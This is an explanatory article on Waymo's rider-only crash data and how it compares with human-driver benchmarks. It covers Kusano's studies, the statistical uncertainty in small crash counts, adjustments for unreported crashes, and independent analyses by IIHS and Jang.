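By early 2023, Waymo had enough driverless travel to report on actual crashes. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined one million miles driven in parts of California and Arizona with no human behind the wheel, which Waymo calls rider-only driving. The cars had 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects, nine of which caused no damage, and no injuries were reported. None of the contacts happened at an intersection or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and in 55% the Waymo car was stopped.

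Only two of the 20 events were comparable to the police-reported, tow-away crashes in NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System. Victor and colleagues argued that a fair comparison should count only crashes like these, because human drivers' minor bumps seldom enter the records.

Two crashes are too few to establish a rate. If crashes occur independently at a constant average rate, a count of two in a million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, at 95% confidence. The absence of injuries is similarly uninformative. When a fleet should have λ injury crashes on average, the probability that it has none is

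P(0) = e^−λ

If human drivers on the same streets had one injury crash per million miles, an equally dangerous ADS would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The chance of zero injury crashes would fall below 5% only if the ADS's true rate were above about three per million miles.

Deaths are far rarer, at about 1.4 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2007, when 41,059 people died over roughly three trillion miles of driving. A fleet with that death rate would drive a million miles without a death almost 99% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's rate was lower would take about 220 million miles without a death.

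Victor and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the results, together with Waymo's earlier data and simulations, supported the claim that its system was "successful at reducing injuries and fatalities today". For fatalities, nearly all the support had to come from the simulations. They also reported that in every collision between vehicles, the other driver had broken a road rule or behaved dangerously. This is encouraging, but careful human drivers also get hit by careless ones. To show that Waymo's cars were safer, the researchers needed many more miles of driving and data on how often human drivers crashed on the same kinds of roads.

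## Comparing Waymo's crash record with human drivers

Kusano's main studies at Waymo compare two crash rates:

reduction = 1 − (Cₐ / Mₐ) / (Cₕ / Mₕ)

Here C is the number of vehicles in crashes of a given severity, M is miles driven, and the subscripts stand for the automated fleet and for human drivers. Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. Waymo's mileage comes from the company's own records. The human crash counts come from state databases of police reports, and the human mileage comes from government traffic estimates. Kusano and colleagues give both rates in incidents per million miles (IPMM).

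In an October 2026 interview with Turnbull for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Kusano said of Waymo's cars, "We know exactly when and where they drove. For humans, it's not as easy."

### Building the human benchmark

Kusano told Turnbull that the team filters the human data by vehicle type, road type and geography. The benchmark therefore covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated the rates in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2024). The rates differ greatly by location. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) includes an early set of these benchmarks, which put police-reported injury crashes at 1.29 per million miles in Phoenix and 3.79 in San Francisco.

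The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. According to Waymo, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's own figure counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers by more than three quarters.

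Some of the crashes Waymo reports have no counterpart in the human data. Police databases usually leave parked cars out of the vehicle count, along with cars that made no contact. Kusano and colleagues therefore excluded collisions with a properly parked Waymo, and one case in which two human-driven vehicles collided behind a Waymo without touching it. This applies the same rule to Waymo and human drivers, but it would also exclude a crash that a Waymo caused without contact.

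Even within a city, some streets are more dangerous than others. A method by Chen and colleagues weights the human rate by where Waymo drives. In outline,

B = Σₖ (mₖ / M) · bₖ

where mₖ is Waymo's mileage in area k, M is its total mileage and bₖ is the human crash rate in that area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people crash at 6 IPMM downtown and 2 IPMM in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. The citywide rate is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown, the weighted benchmark is 4.8. A fleet that crashes at 2.8 IPMM looks average by the first figure and 42% better than average by the second.

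The weighting does not account for time of day. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so nobody can yet match them to the hours when Waymo's cars drive most.

Scanlon and colleagues collected rules of this kind in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which Waymo says is becoming an international standard. One rule is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash lowers the crash rate by 50% if the starting point is 250,000, but by only 25% if it is 750,000.

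### Correcting for unreported crashes

NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas the Standing General Order originally required Waymo to report crashes with any damage. To account for unreported injury crashes, Kusano and colleagues divide the police-reported human rate by about 0.68, which raises it by nearly half.

No correction for underreporting works well for crashes with minor damage. In the 2023 version of the study, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 8% lower than a benchmark from adjusted police reports and 71% lower than one from ride-hail drivers in instrumented cars. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found little difference in the same city, with 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless pilot and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. If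 Uber drivers report a smaller share of their minor crashes than Waymo does, the real difference is larger. Kusano and colleagues urged caution about all the property-damage results and put more weight on injuries and police-reported crashes.

### One more injury crash

The first full comparison covered 7.14 million rider-only miles through October 2023, nearly all in Phoenix and San Francisco. Kusano and colleagues posted it that December, reporting 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.78 for human drivers, an 85% reduction. A July 2024 revision kept the 85% figure. The journal version reported rates of 0.6 and 2.80, an 80% reduction.

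One crash in Phoenix accounts for the change. Its report listed the injury severity as unknown, but someone had gone to the hospital, and the team reclassified it as an injury crash, raising Waymo's count from three to four. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had 20 injury crashes over the same distance, so each Waymo crash changed the headline figure by five percentage points. Waymo's research page for the study still shows the older figure.

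The main finding holds after the correction. With four crashes, a 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.15 to 1.43 incidents per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 2.80. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the reduction would still be about 71%. Waymo had 15 police-reported crashes, 55% fewer than the roughly 33 expected at the benchmark rate.

With the extra crash, the Phoenix injury comparison was no longer statistically significant. The confidence interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate now ran from 0.05 to 1.01, so it included 1, which means no difference. However, the Python code in the paper's appendix halves the permitted error twice, so its intervals correspond to 97.5% confidence instead of 95%. A 95% interval would end at about 0.91, and the Phoenix result would be significant.

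### Which crashes Waymo avoids

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56.7 million miles, eight times as many as in the previous study, and drew the first statistical conclusions about serious injuries. They also divided crashes into eleven types, taken from categories already common in human crash databases, because the finer conflict typology of 2023 requires details that police reports often lack.

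The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes. That figure was still 96% in June 2026, when Waymo reported these counts of injury crashes for the main types:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
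| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideswipe and other lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided. Front-to-rear crashes, the subject of Kusano's doctoral work, show the smallest improvement and make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. An automated car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

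Splitting the data by crash type also makes each comparison less certain. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes and could easily have had four, although the reduction would still have been 94%. The correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city where its cars drive.

### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. "Compared to humans, Waymo has 95% fewer serious injury-or-worse crashes," Kusano told Turnbull. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, and its published rates imply that it had three such crashes while human drivers would have had about 58.

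Although Waymo's count is only three crashes, the gap is now wide enough that one reclassified crash would matter little. A fourth would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Ten additional cases would lower the reduction to 78%.

According to Turnbull, Kusano defined serious-injury crashes as ones that send people to the hospital. Waymo's published definition is narrower and includes only crashes in which a police officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The human figure uses this narrower definition too, so the comparison is fair, but it excludes many people who go to the hospital after a crash.

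Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles and, in June 2026, 94% fewer at 220 million. With so few crashes, this increase is poor evidence that the software improved. Another 50 million miles without a serious-injury crash would produce about the same change.

For injuries of any severity, the reduction was 82%, close to the first study's 80%. But Waymo's rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67 IPMM, and the human benchmark rose from 2.80 to 3.77, mostly because Waymo now drives a smaller share of its miles in Phoenix, where crash rates are low.

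Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than the combined results. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, but a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's rate of all injury crashes in Atlanta was about 87% lower than that of human drivers, which is better evidence because it is based on more crashes.

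### Checks from outside the company

The 2023 study's seven authors all worked for Waymo, which gains commercially from good results. The company replies that the work passed peer review and that anyone can download the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data to repeat the calculations. Public data makes errors easier to find, but a study by an outside team that chooses its own method is a stronger test.

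In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took 977 incidents from mid-2021 through 2024 and discarded about a quarter, such as those on private property or with a person driving. They read the description of each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

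Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. One possible reason is that California does not require police to send reports of non-injury crashes to the state database, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues also used human crash rates for whole urbanized areas, without giving more weight to the busier streets where a taxi fleet is likely to do most of its driving. Both would make Waymo's advantage look smaller, but they don't show that the true reduction in San Francisco was much larger than 35%.

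Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Cicchino's findings raised the concern that automatic braking leads to more rear impacts. Some of Waymo's stops may still cause rear impacts, but not enough to raise its overall rate above that of human drivers.

The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses mileage figures from Waymo, since no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and it relies on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Waymo also quotes David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", where he praises the company's release of data.

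Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the mileage problem by comparing what types of crashes happened instead of how often they happened. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions of 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, then compared the incidents with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The main results covered driverless cars, of which Waymo's made up 79%. As a share of all crashes, those in which one car turns across another's path were 23% to 46% as common for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were 19% to 56% as common.

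A crash type's share of all crashes cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often overall. But that share falls when the type declines by a larger percentage than the total, so Jang's results are consistent with the large reductions that Kusano and colleagues reported for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The single-vehicle result is more reliable. The model tended to put too many crashes in that category, which made a lower share harder to find, whereas Jang could not use the federal data to directly check how the model classified turning crashes.

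Jang also found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one.

The same analysis found problems with the company descriptions. Separate data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. It also classified 7.5% of injury crashes as not requiring a call to the police because the descriptions didn't mention the injury. Teoh and colleagues may therefore have missed some reportable crashes too. If they missed a fifth of Waymo's, its reduction would be 60% instead of 68%.

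### Objections to the comparison

An error in Waymo's mileage figures would affect both its own studies and the IIHS one. But Waymo's injury crash rate would match the human benchmark only if the company had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports.

A more substantial problem is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%, even though its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

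Jang found that among the more severe driverless crashes, 14% of those with an empty car injured someone, compared with 44% of those with people on board and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between the automated fleets and human drivers. If the same proportions applied to Waymo's injury crashes, having passengers in every car would lower its 82% reduction to roughly 72%. The estimate is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different speeds. Preventing injuries by running empty cars benefits a city, but it isn't evidence of how well the cars drive.

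The results also apply only to some roads and weather. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have so far driven few miles, and the cities involved get little snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Kusano and colleagues compare the fleet with all driving in an area and treat a comparison on the same routes as a separate research question. Quartz incorrectly described their comparison as one with human drivers on identical routes.

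Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for one. In the 2023 study, Kusano and colleagues put the national rate at 22.3 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles on surface streets. At that rate, a fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. If all three were, a fleet that matched the national rate would have a record at least that good about 15% of the time. Simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler suggest that Waymo's cars would prevent many deaths, but there is not yet enough road data to confirm this.

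A further objection is that the average driver sets too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, many of them in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo answers that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current crash rates, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which it had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but still includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. To match Waymo's injury crash rate, careful drivers would need a rate less than a fifth of the average, which may be possible for some of them.

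Kusano and colleagues accept part of this objection. They wrote that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself show an "absence of unreasonable risk", Waymo's standard for releasing its system, because the human population includes so much risky driving. They treat crash rates as one part of a larger safety case, which also includes simulated tests against an attentive driver and checks on how the cars behave in traffic.

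Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Turnbull listed reports from Atlanta of Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, into an active crime scene and into floodwater. Kusano acknowledged that Waymo was constantly trying to improve.
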